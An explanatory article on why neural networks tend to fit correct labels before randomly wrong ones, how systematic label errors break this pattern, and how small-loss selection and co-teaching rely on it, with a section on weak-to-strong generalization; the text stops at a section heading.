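# The assumption that neural networks learn correct labels first, and small-loss sample selection

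## Noisy labels and the assumption that correct ones are learned first

Supervised training adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels, which are the answers supplied with the training examples. Labels come from people, search engines and other models, and some are wrong. Reported error rates in real datasets range from 8.0% to 38.5%, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020). A large network can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones if it trains for long enough, and it then does worse on new examples.

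When label errors are random, networks usually learn to predict the correct labels before the wrong ones. Two common techniques use this order to limit the damage from wrong labels. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted all its labels. Small-loss selection trains only on the examples whose given labels the network currently predicts best. In co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks pick these examples for each other. Neither technique requires knowing which labels are correct, so the user gets no warning from either when the network doesn't learn the correct ones first.

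### Training and loss

A network that sorts photographs into ten classes outputs ten probabilities for each photograph, which sum to one. A loss function turns these probabilities and the photograph's label into a number that is large when the prediction is poor. The training procedure draws a small random batch of examples, averages their losses, changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

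The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. When each example has a single label, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label:

loss = −ln p(given label)

A label predicted at 0.9 costs 0.105. A label predicted at 0.1 costs 2.303, about twenty-two times as much.

The loss formula uses the given label, not the true one. Suppose the network looks at a photograph of a dog and outputs 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The loss is 0.105 if the dataset's label is "dog", and 2.303 if an annotator wrote "cat" by mistake. In this case, a high loss is a fair sign of a wrong label. But if the network has learned to output 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" on such photographs, the losses are swapped and the mistaken label has the lower loss. Loss measures how well the network's output agrees with the given label, so it is evidence of whether that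 label is correct only under a further assumption about what the network has learned by that point.

The assumption that networks learn correct labels first usually comes from a contrast between learning shared patterns and memorization, which means fitting an example's label individually. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a definition by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman that makes this contrast measurable. The network is trained many times with a given example and many times without it, and the memorization score is the difference between the two probabilities of predicting that example's label. If the probability is 0.95 with the example and 0.05 without it, the score is 0.90, and little else in the data supports the label. A correctly labelled dog among thousands scores close to zero because the network can learn the label from the other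 dogs, while a dog scores high if it is the only one labelled "truck". Song and colleagues summarize experiments on memorization which found that networks learn simple general patterns first and gradually fit the noisy labels afterwards.

### Random and systematic errors

Random noise consists of label errors that occur by chance, regardless of what the example contains. For instance, a software fault might replace the label of a dog photograph with a random one, so that "truck" is as likely as "cat". In the standard model, with K classes and noise rate δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the other classes with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a dog photograph keeps its correct label 60% of the time and is labelled "truck" about 4.4% of the time.

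Under class-conditional noise, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. Song and colleagues give the example of dogs, which annotators confuse with cats more often than with fish.

Input-dependent noise varies from one example to the next. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) lower the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur, snout and ears disappear and the silhouette could pass for a black cat. That photograph is more likely to be labeled "cat" than a sharp one. These three noise models are still the usual ones in current work, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) treats the class-conditional and input-dependent kinds as the more realistic ones.

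A systematic error follows a rule computable from the input, so that similar inputs get the same wrong label. Imagine an annotator who writes "cat" for every dog photographed indoors. Mathematically this is an extreme case of input-dependent noise, with an error probability near one in some region of inputs and near zero elsewhere, but the extreme behaves differently from the rest. If each blurry dog has a 30% chance of a wrong label, most blurry dogs still carry the label "dog", and a network can learn the right answer from the majority. Among the indoor dogs there is no such majority. (The word has a looser use as well: *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces class-dependent noise to "systematic confusion between classes", where chance may still decide which dogs become cats.)

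A short calculation for two classes shows how much turns on this. Let random noise flip each label with probability η, and take a classifier whose true error rate is e. It disagrees with the given label when it is right and the label was flipped, or when it is wrong and the label was not, which gives

disagreement = (1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)e

When 20% of binary labels are flipped at random (η = 0.2), a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the given labels, a classifier with 10% true errors disagrees with 26%, and one with 30% true errors disagrees with 38%. As long as η is below one half, the more accurate classifier also fits the noisy labels better. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives this as the reason why simply minimizing disagreement with the given labels works under random noise.

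If the same 20% of wrong labels come from a rule the annotator follows, a classifier that always predicts the true label still disagrees with 20% of the given labels. A classifier that has learned both the truth and the annotator's rule matches all of them, so it scores higher when measured against the given labels. Collecting more labels from the same annotator gives the same result.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general limit. Its "relative signal strength" compares, at each input, how far the most likely given label leads its rivals with how far the true label leads them. If the truth is certain and the given labels fall on the true class and two others with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the strength is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The strength is zero where the most likely given label is wrong. If inputs with zero strength can make up a share ε of the data,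 every learning rule that sees only the noisy labels has, in the worst case, an excess error of at least ε(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, however much data it gets. For two classes and a share of 10%, that is five percentage points.

The bound holds only "without additional assumptions", and pretraining on other data arguably introduces such assumptions. The bound also concerns what a network can eventually learn from the labels and doesn't determine the order in which it learns. A network might well learn the truth about dogs before the annotator's rule about indoor photographs if the rule is harder to learn.

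Much of the theory excludes systematic errors by assumption. One common condition, Massart noise, keeps the chance of a flipped label below one half at every input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two flip probabilities at each input to sum to less than one, so that the label is informative at every input and not only on average. Diochnos notes that error rates can exceed one half in practice when a previously trained model supplies the labels, because that model may be biased on parts of the domain.

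### Three claims in one assumption

The statement that networks learn correct labels first, as people use it to filter data, contains three claims:

1. The network fits correct labels earlier than wrong ones.
2. At some moment in training the losses of correct and wrong labels separate, with the correct ones lower.
3. Someone without access to the true labels can find that moment, and the cut-off between low and high losses.

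Even if a network learns correct labels before wrong ones on average, their losses can overlap too much to separate them reliably. A correctly labelled dog of a rare breed shares little with the other dogs, so the network has to memorize it much as it memorizes a mistake. Its loss stays high for a long time, and a cut-off discards it. Discarding such examples does harm, since research that Wei and colleagues review found that memorizing rare examples improves performance on similar rare cases. Wrong labels can also have losses low enough to pass the cut-off. Song and colleagues plot the losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at the point where the network fits half its training labels. Many correct labels have smaller losses than the wrong ones under symmetric noise, but the two distributions largely overlap under asymmetric noise, where errors favour particular classes.

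A separation in loss between correct and wrong labels can also be hard to locate because it is temporary. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.303 on every example, and once it has fitted all the labels its loss is near zero on every example, so the useful period lies somewhere between. With a few hundred true labels, one could track accuracy on them and stop training at the peak. Without them, the obvious substitute is accuracy on held-out given labels, but if the errors follow a rule, this accuracy rises as the network learns the rule.

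Choosing the cut-off also requires an estimate of the error rate. Keeping the 60% of examples with the lowest losses makes sense if about 40% of the labels are wrong. Diochnos notes that learning algorithms often need an upper bound on the error rate, and describes how to estimate one from the data when the noise is random. If the errors follow a consistent rule, it may be impossible to estimate the rate from the data. For example, a dataset in which every indoor dog is labelled "cat" looks like a correctly labelled dataset for a slightly unusual task.

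If a network does not learn correct labels first, the losses may still separate correct labels from incorrect ones, but with the incorrect labels having the smaller losses. Small-loss selection then keeps the mislabeled examples and discards the correctly labeled ones.

### Supervisors, students and labels that nobody can check

The same problem arises in research on language models, where the source of the labels is called the supervisor and the model trained on them is called the student. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) examined students that are more capable than their supervisors. They were concerned with future models that produce work people cannot reliably judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. They used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained it on true labels for a task, had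 it label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. If the larger model ends up more accurate than the small one, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

To measure how much more accurate, they also trained the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

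PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0% when the student is no better than its supervisor and 100% when it reaches the ceiling. In one experiment in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor had an accuracy of 83.80%, the student 89.50% and the ceiling 93.40%. The student gained 5.70 of a possible 9.60 points, a PGR of 59.38%. Because the gap is so narrow, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by more than ten points, so small differences in PGR deserve little weight.

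Similar-looking percentages may also measure different things. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "recovery" measured from the student's performance before training, whereas PGR is measured from the supervisor's performance. One student in the paper improved from 65.1% to 69.3% under a supervisor with 43.1%, against a ceiling of 73.8%. Its recovery was 48.3%, but the PGR formula gives about 85% for the same figures.

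A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. To score higher, it has to disagree with the supervisor's labels more often where they are wrong than where they are right. Burns and colleagues had some reason to expect this, since a large pretrained model may already represent the task well and need the labels only to bring out that knowledge. They also described their supervisors' errors as input-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

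Computing a PGR requires true labels for both the ceiling and the test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes two researchers who spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, and a team of AI agents that reached 0.97 within five days. The agents sent their predictions to a server that held the true labels and returned a score. For a task that no human can evaluate, there are no true labels to put on such a server. Burns and colleagues make the same point, and they describe using true labels to choose a stopping point as cheating.

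The remaining signals are the supervisor's labels, its confidence in them, and the student's behaviour during training. The student's loss is the easiest of these to use because training computes it anyway. One method that the agents in the study by Wen and colleagues devised measures how far the loss on each example drops between the first and last time it appears in training. It treats a large drop as a sign of real structure and a drop near zero as a sign of noise, then moves the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest drops towards an even split. This method had a PGR of 0.62. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also treat the task as deciding which labels to trust, but they train a filter on the supervisor's internal activations, which requires true labels from a related dataset.

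A large drop in loss shows that the student has learned a pattern in the labels, but that pattern may include the supervisor's consistent mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that a student could learn to imitate systematic errors if they are easy enough to learn. The loss on those wrong labels would then fall early and by a large amount, so small-loss selection would keep them.

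## Why networks fit correct labels before random errors

Researchers discovered the order in which networks fit their labels while studying why networks do well on new examples. Modern networks usually do so even though they often have more parameters than training examples, and classical theory suggests that such a model should memorize its training set and fail on anything new. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) measured how much a network can memorize. They assigned random labels to all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained several standard classifiers on them without changing any settings.

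The networks fitted nearly all of the random labels. A small Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test photographs, where guessing gives 10%. It scored 85.75% on the test photographs when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

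Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The network again fitted every training label at every level of corruption, but as the share of random labels grew, it took longer to do so and did worse on the test images. A large network may therefore have fitted the wrong labels as completely as the correct ones by the end of training, so any difference in how well it fits them has to appear earlier.

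### Simple shared patterns come first

If a network stored every training example separately, no example should be easier to learn than another. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right on nearly every run and others wrong on nearly every run. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the examples differed in difficulty about as much as they would by chance. With real images and random labels, the differences were much smaller than with real data but still larger than chance would produce, which they took as a sign that the network still made some use of shared patterns.

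They also measured how complicated the learned function was. They called an image a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255, could alter the predicted class. A person could not see so small a change. If many images are critical samples, the boundaries between predicted classes run close to many images and must be convoluted. The share of critical samples rose during training on both real and random data, and it was higher for networks trained on random data.

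The most frequently cited experiment used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the labels of 20% to 80% of the training examples randomized. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels. It then fell as the network fitted the rest, while the share of critical samples rose steeply. Early stopping is meant to end training near the accuracy peak.

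Validation accuracy is measured on new images, so it doesn't show what the network does with the mislabelled images in its training set. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, trained a 34-layer network, and recorded whether it predicted the true class, the wrong given label or some third class for each mislabelled photograph. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of them, but it later switched to the wrong labels. A dog photograph labelled "truck" would typically be classified as "dog" for a while and then as "truck".

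The early peak in validation accuracy appeared even when Arpit and colleagues randomized 80% of the labels. This makes sense because random labels spread evenly over the ten classes, so the correct label is still the most common one for each digit. Among images of a 7, 28% would be labeled "7" (the 20% with untouched labels plus a tenth of the other 80%), against 8% for each of the other digits. The correct label would stop being the most common only if every label were random.

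In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a fully connected network on MNIST. In one condition, every training label was wrong, each drawn at random from the nine incorrect digits. The network's accuracy on test images fell to 0.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only score so far below chance by recognizing the digits. The network learned, for example, that images shaped like a 7 are never labeled "7" in this dataset. The study covers one architecture, two small image datasets and artificial noise, but it is hard to see how a preference for correct labels could produce this result.

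The experiments of Arpit and colleagues support the claim that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples. A label's correctness can't itself make a network learn it earlier, because training uses only the given labels. Under random noise, the most common label among similar images is nearly always the correct one, so a network that fits the shared pattern first also fits most correct labels first. Even then, networks learn some correct labels late. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, note that networks also learn some wrong labels early, and some correct and wrong labels at the same time, which is a problem for any filter that relies only on when a network learned each label.

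### Why shared patterns are faster to fit

Each training example has a gradient, which determines how to change the network's weights to lower the loss on that example fastest. A training step uses the average gradient over the batch. A thousand photographs of dogs labelled "dog" have much in common, so they push the weights in similar directions and their contributions add up. If some of the dogs have random labels instead, one pushes the weights towards predicting "truck" and another towards "frog", so much of their combined effect cancels out.

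Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, proposed this explanation after comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. Accuracy rose from the start on true labels, but on random labels it rose quickly only after a "hunting stage" with small gradients and hardly any progress. They suggest that during this stage the network rearranges its internal features until its later layers represent images with the same random label similarly, after which the gradients point in similar directions again. However, they inferred the behaviour of the weights from gradients with respect to the input pixels, so the cancellation is their interpretation of the curves. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that, for much of training, the gradients of mislabelled CIFAR-10 images were spread over more directions than those of correctly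 labelled ones.

In a simplified model one can calculate how much faster the shared pattern is. Suppose the network's features are fixed, so that each example i has a fixed list of numbers φ_i, and training only adjusts the weights w that combine them. The output for example i is f_i = φ_i · w. Take the squared loss, which is half the sum of (y_i − f_i)² over all examples, where y_i is the given label written as a number. The residual r_i = y_i − f_i is the part of the label that the model hasn't fitted yet. A gradient step of size η changes the weights by

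Δw = η Σ_j r_j φ_j

and this changes the output for example i by

Δf_i = η Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j) r_j

The product φ_i · φ_j measures how similar two examples are in their features, and it determines how far a step taken for example j also moves the output for example i. With these products collected in a matrix K, the residuals after the step are

r_new = r − ηKr

K has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, along each of which it acts as multiplication by a single number λ_i. Each of these directions is a pattern across the training set, such as "raise the output for all dogs together" or "raise it for this dog and lower it for the others". A step multiplies the residual along direction i by (1 − ηλ_i). For small steps and training time t, this gives

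r_i(t) = exp(−ηλ_i t) · r_i(0)

The residual along each direction shrinks at a speed that depends on λ_i. With η = 1, a direction with λ = 1 has exp(−5), or 0.7%, of its residual left at t = 5, while a direction with λ = 0.01 still has exp(−0.05), or 95%. The slower direction doesn't reach 0.7% until t = 500.

A hundred dog photographs are enough to produce a gap of this size. If each has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other, the direction that moves all the dogs together has λ = 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, because fitting each photograph helps to fit the rest. Any direction that raises some dogs and lowers others by the same total has λ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The ratio is 101 to 1, and rescaling time makes the two values 1 and roughly 0.01. With only ten dogs, the ratio would be 11 to 1.

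Now write "dog" as +1 and "cat" as −1, and let 20 of the 100 dogs have the label "cat" by chance. The average label is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The labels therefore split into a shared part, which is 0.6 for every dog, and an isolated part, which is +0.4 for the correctly labelled dogs and −1.6 for the others. Starting from outputs of zero, training goes as follows:

| Time t | Shared part left to fit | Isolated part left to fit | Output for a dog labelled "dog" | Output for a dog labelled "cat" |
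|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 95% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 47 | 0% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 1.00 | −0.99 |

At t = 5 the model classifies all the dogs as "dog", including the twenty labeled "cat". It switches to "cat" for those twenty at about t = 47 and has nearly memorized their labels by t = 500. Liu and colleagues saw the same sequence in their 34-layer network. Because the random errors don't cancel completely, they lower the shared part from 1 to 0.6, so the model learns "dog" less firmly than it would from correct labels.

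The formula does not depend on the true class. If 80 of the 100 dogs were labeled "cat", all the signs would reverse. The model would first call every dog a cat, and it would fit the twenty correct labels only after t = 47. The calculation also depends on the twenty wrong labels falling on dogs with nothing else in common. If those dogs shared a feature, the direction separating them from the other dogs would have a larger λ, and the model would fit their wrong labels sooner.

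Unlike this model, a real network has features that change during training, usually minimizes cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and has λ values that don't split neatly into a large one and many small ones. A correctly labelled image of a rare dog breed, with little similarity to the rest, also lies mostly along slow directions.

### What two proofs assume

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) extended this argument to a network whose features change. Their network has one hidden layer, which gradient descent trains on the squared loss. They split the residual into the difference between the network's outputs and the true labels, and the difference between the true and given labels. In their setting, the first part lies along fast directions and the second along slow ones. As long as the weights stay near their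 starting values, these directions hardly change, and the network behaves much like the fixed-feature model.

The proof assumes that the inputs form K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and that all members of a cluster have the same true label, a number between −1 and 1. The labels of different classes are at least δ apart. For a given separation between clusters, the maximum permitted radius shrinks as 1/K². The hidden layer must be wide, with between K² and K⁴ units. Within each cluster, at most a share ρ of the labels may be wrong, where ρ is no more than δ/8. Under these conditions, after at most on the order of K steps, the network with high probability predicts the true label for every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples.

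The condition on ρ can be understood through averages. Early in training, the network gives nearly the same output for all members of a cluster, close to the average of their given labels. Changing a share ρ of the labels by at most 2 each moves that average by at most 2ρ. With ρ ≤ δ/8, the shift is at most δ/4, and the output stays closer to the true label than to any other, since the halfway point to any other label is at least δ/2 away. The theorem allows 25% wrong labels in each cluster for two classes with labels −1 and 1, but only 2.8% for ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1. Networks in the experiments tolerate far more noise than that, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

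Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the errors to be random. It holds even if an adversary picks which labels to change, as long as no cluster exceeds the limit. A low average error rate over the whole dataset isn't enough, because the proof needs a bound on the errors in each cluster. If an annotator mislabels every member of one cluster, ρ is 1 there, and the theorem doesn't apply.

A second theorem in the same paper explains why memorization takes longer. To give two inputs a distance ε apart outputs that differ by δ, the weights must move a distance from their starting values that grows in proportion to δ/ε. The weights must therefore move far to memorize the label "cat" for one dog among nearly identical dogs, but much less far to fit that label to the whole group. Consistent with this, when the paper's experiment trained a network on 3,000 MNIST images, the weights ended up further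 from their starting values as the share of corrupted labels increased.

They also checked whether real images have the few fast directions that the proof relies on. For 10,000 photographs of airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and a network with about 270,000 parameters, they computed the singular values of the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. Only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, both before and after training. Because the square of a singular value plays the role of λ, all the other directions were at least a hundred times slower than the fastest, about the same gap as in the dog example.

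Liu and colleagues use a simpler model, a linear classifier, and a loss more common in practice, cross-entropy. They draw the inputs from two round clouds in a space of p dimensions, centred on v and −v, and an input's true class is the cloud it comes from. With probability Δ, they replace an example's label with the result of a coin toss, so half of the replaced labels are wrong, or 20% of all labels when Δ = 0.4. The analysis applies when the noise in each dimension is small and the number of examples n and the dimension p are both very large, with p between (1 − Δ/2)n and n. With 10,000 examples and Δ = 0.4, p would lie between 8,000 and 10,000.

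At the start of training, the classifier's outputs are all close to zero, so every example pulls about equally hard. A correctly labelled example pulls the classifier towards v, the direction that separates the classes, and a wrongly labelled one pulls it the opposite way. If 80% of the labels are correct and 20% are wrong, the average pull is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times v. In general it is 1 − Δ times v, where Δ is twice the fraction of wrong labels. Each example also pulls in a direction of its own, given by its random offset from the centre of its cloud, but these pulls are spread over thousands of dimensions. Early in training, the classifier's accuracy at predicting the true classes of the wrongly labelled examples rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.

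As the classifier fits the correctly labelled examples, its errors on them shrink and they contribute less to the gradient, while its errors on the wrongly labelled examples grow and those contribute more. Eventually the wrongly labelled examples dominate the gradient and move the classifier along directions unrelated to v. Because p is large enough compared with n, there are enough such directions to fit every wrong label, and in the limit of long training the classifier memorizes all the wrong labels.

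Liu and colleagues rely on randomness in several places where Li and colleagues need only a bound. The average pull equals (1 − Δ) times v because the errors don't depend on where an example lies in its cloud. The claim about accuracy on mislabelled examples relies on those examples being a random subset, and so resembling the others. The final memorization result comes from counting the labellings of the points that a linear classifier can fit, and it assumes that each label is wrong independently of the others. If an annotator instead mislabelled every example on one side of its cloud, the errors would add a second shared direction to the average pull, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

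The analysis also led to a method. Since the correctly labelled examples lose their influence once the network has fitted them, Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that ties the network to its own earlier predictions:

(λ/n) Σ log(1 − p · t)

Here λ is a chosen weight (unrelated to the eigenvalues above), p is the network's list of class probabilities for an example, and t is a target list computed from the network's past outputs. The term gets smaller as p agrees more closely with t. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels randomly flipped, the network with this term kept predicting the true class for mislabelled photographs instead of memorizing their wrong labels. The method preserves the network's early predictions, so it helps only if they were correct.

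### How memorization differs between networks

If shared patterns come from the data and memorization depends on a network's random initial weights, then separately trained networks should learn similar patterns but memorize differently. Gu and Tresp found this in 2019 when they compared what networks with different initial weights, sizes and architectures had learned for each class. The results were very similar across networks trained on true labels and very different across networks trained on random ones.

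Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the comparison on unseen images with 20 networks per condition. Networks that had fitted the same random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more with each other as training went on. Shwartz and colleagues had found that networks trained on the same partly mislabelled data learn the correct labels at about the same time, but learn a given wrong label at different times. They used this spread in timing to build a filter for wrong labels.

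Attri and Guth also counted the epochs, or passes through the training set, that a network needs to fit 95% of the labels. For a training set of n images, the number of epochs followed the formula a + b/n. The constant a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, while b was about 75,000 for both. On the full set of 50,000 images, the network needs roughly 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones, a ratio of three. On a sixteenth of the data, it needs about 34 and 59, a ratio of 1.7. The relative advantage of true labels thus shrinks when fewer examples share each pattern, as the dog example would suggest. Each network was trained on either all true or all random labels, so results may differ for a mixed dataset.

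Random labels have nothing in common, so adding more of them shouldn't make each one easier to memorize, yet the number of epochs needed to memorize them fell as the dataset grew. It fell even when the images were random pixels, at least when the batch size and learning rate stayed the same. Attri and Guth don't explain why. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues had reported the opposite, that larger datasets needed more epochs when they replaced part of the images with noise. The two studies used different networks, and Arpit and colleagues counted epochs until training accuracy reached 100%, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

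Networks also memorize correctly labeled examples, and this can overlap with learning. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on the ordinary ImageNet labels and gave each image an additional random label. A single extra layer tried to predict the random label from the classifier's internal features, without influencing those features. This should be impossible if the features describe only what an image has in common with others, and at first it was. The extra layer's accuracy began to climb shortly before epoch 20, around when training and test accuracy started to diverge, and ended near 70%. By then the classifier encoded most images individually, although it never had to fit the random labels.

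Becker and colleagues then penalized the classifier for features that made the random labels predictable. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy, even with a weak penalty. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps on datasets with too few examples of certain kinds of image, which agrees with the research on rare examples that Wei and colleagues review. If so, stopping a network before it memorizes would lower accuracy on these images.

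The gap between learning and memorization also depends on the training settings. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, could greatly reduce how many random labels a network fitted without reducing its accuracy on real data. The measured gap also depends on how accuracy is scored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the measured time for small Transformers to fit random labels was two to fourteen times shorter when accuracy was scored with dropout off instead of on.

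### Experiments in which wrong labels come first

The clearest counterexample with random noise comes from arithmetic. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where results wrap around to 0 after 112. They gave wrong answers to a randomly chosen share of the training sums. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. The difference was modest, but it appeared with four optimizers and in small and large networks. It was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

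The task partly explains this. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no information that 57 is close to 58, so the rule for addition isn't a simple pattern for it to learn. Networks trained on such problems are known for grokking, where they memorize the whole training set and learn the rule only much later. Early on, a correct sum has no large group of similar examples to support it, so the network has to memorize it like any other example. That would remove the advantage of correct labels, but it doesn't explain why the network fits the wrong ones first. Liu and Lu attribute this to their use of the full training set for every update, which can give a wrongly labeled example more influence on the update than a correctly labeled one.

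They report a similar early order for a three-layer network on MNIST, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments because handwritten digits share simple patterns. Timing may explain some of the conflict. When every update uses the full training set, one epoch is one update. With batches of 128 images, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images takes 469 updates, so checking the network only after each epoch would miss anything that happens before the first check. If this is the explanation, the reversal is real but ends too soon to affect small-batch training, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

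Liu and Lu also examined the networks' weights after training. In networks that solve modular addition, the weights of each hidden unit follow a wave pattern, and here one frequency dominated in each unit. They kept that frequency and deleted the rest. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the original network did poorly on new sums because it had fitted the wrong answers, but the filtered network was almost always right. The original network had learned the rule for addition, but the part of its weights devoted to memorized errors kept the rule from showing in its output. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that memorized corrupted labels. Simple classifiers trained on their internal layers can do better on new examples than the networks' own outputs. The loss on an example depends only on the output,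 so a network can assign a low loss to a wrong label while its inner layers still contain the information needed for the right one.

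## How small-loss selection works and when a small loss marks a correct label

Small-loss selection and early stopping both rely on the period in training when a network has fitted most of the correct labels and few of the wrong ones.

### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, introduced the best-known form of small-loss selection. It trains two networks at once, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each training step goes as follows:

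1. Draw a batch of examples (128 in their experiments) and compute each network's loss on every example in it.
2. For each network separately, rank the batch by loss and select the share R with the smallest losses.
3. Update the first network on the second network's selection only.
4. Update the second network on the first network's selection only.

The share R shrinks during the first ten epochs. In epoch T it is

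R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate. If 45% of the labels are wrong, R falls to 77.5% by epoch 5 and to 55% by epoch 10, and stays there for the other 190 epochs. Each network then trains on about 70 of the 128 images in a batch, which is the number of correct labels an average batch contains. Han and colleagues start with nearly the whole batch because networks don't yet memorize wrong labels at that stage. A ranking would also be of little use then, since an untrained network has much the same loss on every example.

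Co-teaching sets its cut-off by rank rather than by loss value, so it discards 45% of every batch even if all the losses in it are nearly equal.

A single network could select its own training examples, but its mistakes would build up. Suppose it selects a dog photograph labelled "truck". Training on the photograph lowers the photograph's loss, so the network is more likely to select it again. When two networks select examples for each other, the one that selected the photograph doesn't train on it directly. The other network does, but it may have a high loss on the photograph and leave it out of its own selection. Han and colleagues compare this to students who find errors in each other's exam papers more easily than in their own.

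The exchange helps only where the two networks make different mistakes. They mostly do under random noise because, as Shwartz and colleagues found, separately trained networks learn a given wrong label at different times. If the wrong labels follow a simple rule, both networks are likely to learn that rule at about the same time, as they do with other shared patterns. Each would then pass the mislabelled examples to the other.

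Co-teaching needs the noise rate in advance. Han and colleagues corrupted the labels themselves and gave the method the true rate. Where the rate is unknown, they suggest estimating it from validation data. They also tested wrong values on MNIST, with half of the labels replaced at random by other digits. Test accuracy was 91.32% when the method discarded 50% of each batch, which matches the noise rate. It was 75.89% when the method discarded 25%, 98.62% at 62.5%, and 79.43% at 75%. The best setting discarded more than the noise rate, probably because the ranking is imperfect and a stricter cut-off removes more of the wrong labels near the boundary. The speed at which R shrinks mattered less. With 45% wrong labels, eight of nine schedules ended with accuracy between 87.3% and 88.4%, and the ninth reached 75.6%.

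In 2018, Han and colleagues tested co-teaching, which trains two networks, on two kinds of label noise. Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. Pair noise gives every mislabelled example of a class the same wrong label, so every mislabelled dog might be labelled a frog. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training ended at 48.87% test accuracy and co-teaching at 74.02%. With 45% pair noise, they ended at 49.50% and 72.62%. A single network trained on small-loss examples reached 71.10% under symmetric noise and 58.14% under pair noise, so adding the second network helped much more under pair noise. On CIFAR-100 with 45% pair noise, co-teaching raised accuracy only slightly, from 31.99% to 34.81%. With only 20% symmetric noise, co-teaching did worse on all three datasets than a method that estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class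 and corrects the predictions accordingly.

These are averages over the last ten of 200 epochs, by which time the ordinary network had memorized many wrong labels. They therefore don't show how much better co-teaching is than ordinary training stopped at the right moment.

### Weights and probabilities instead of a cut-off

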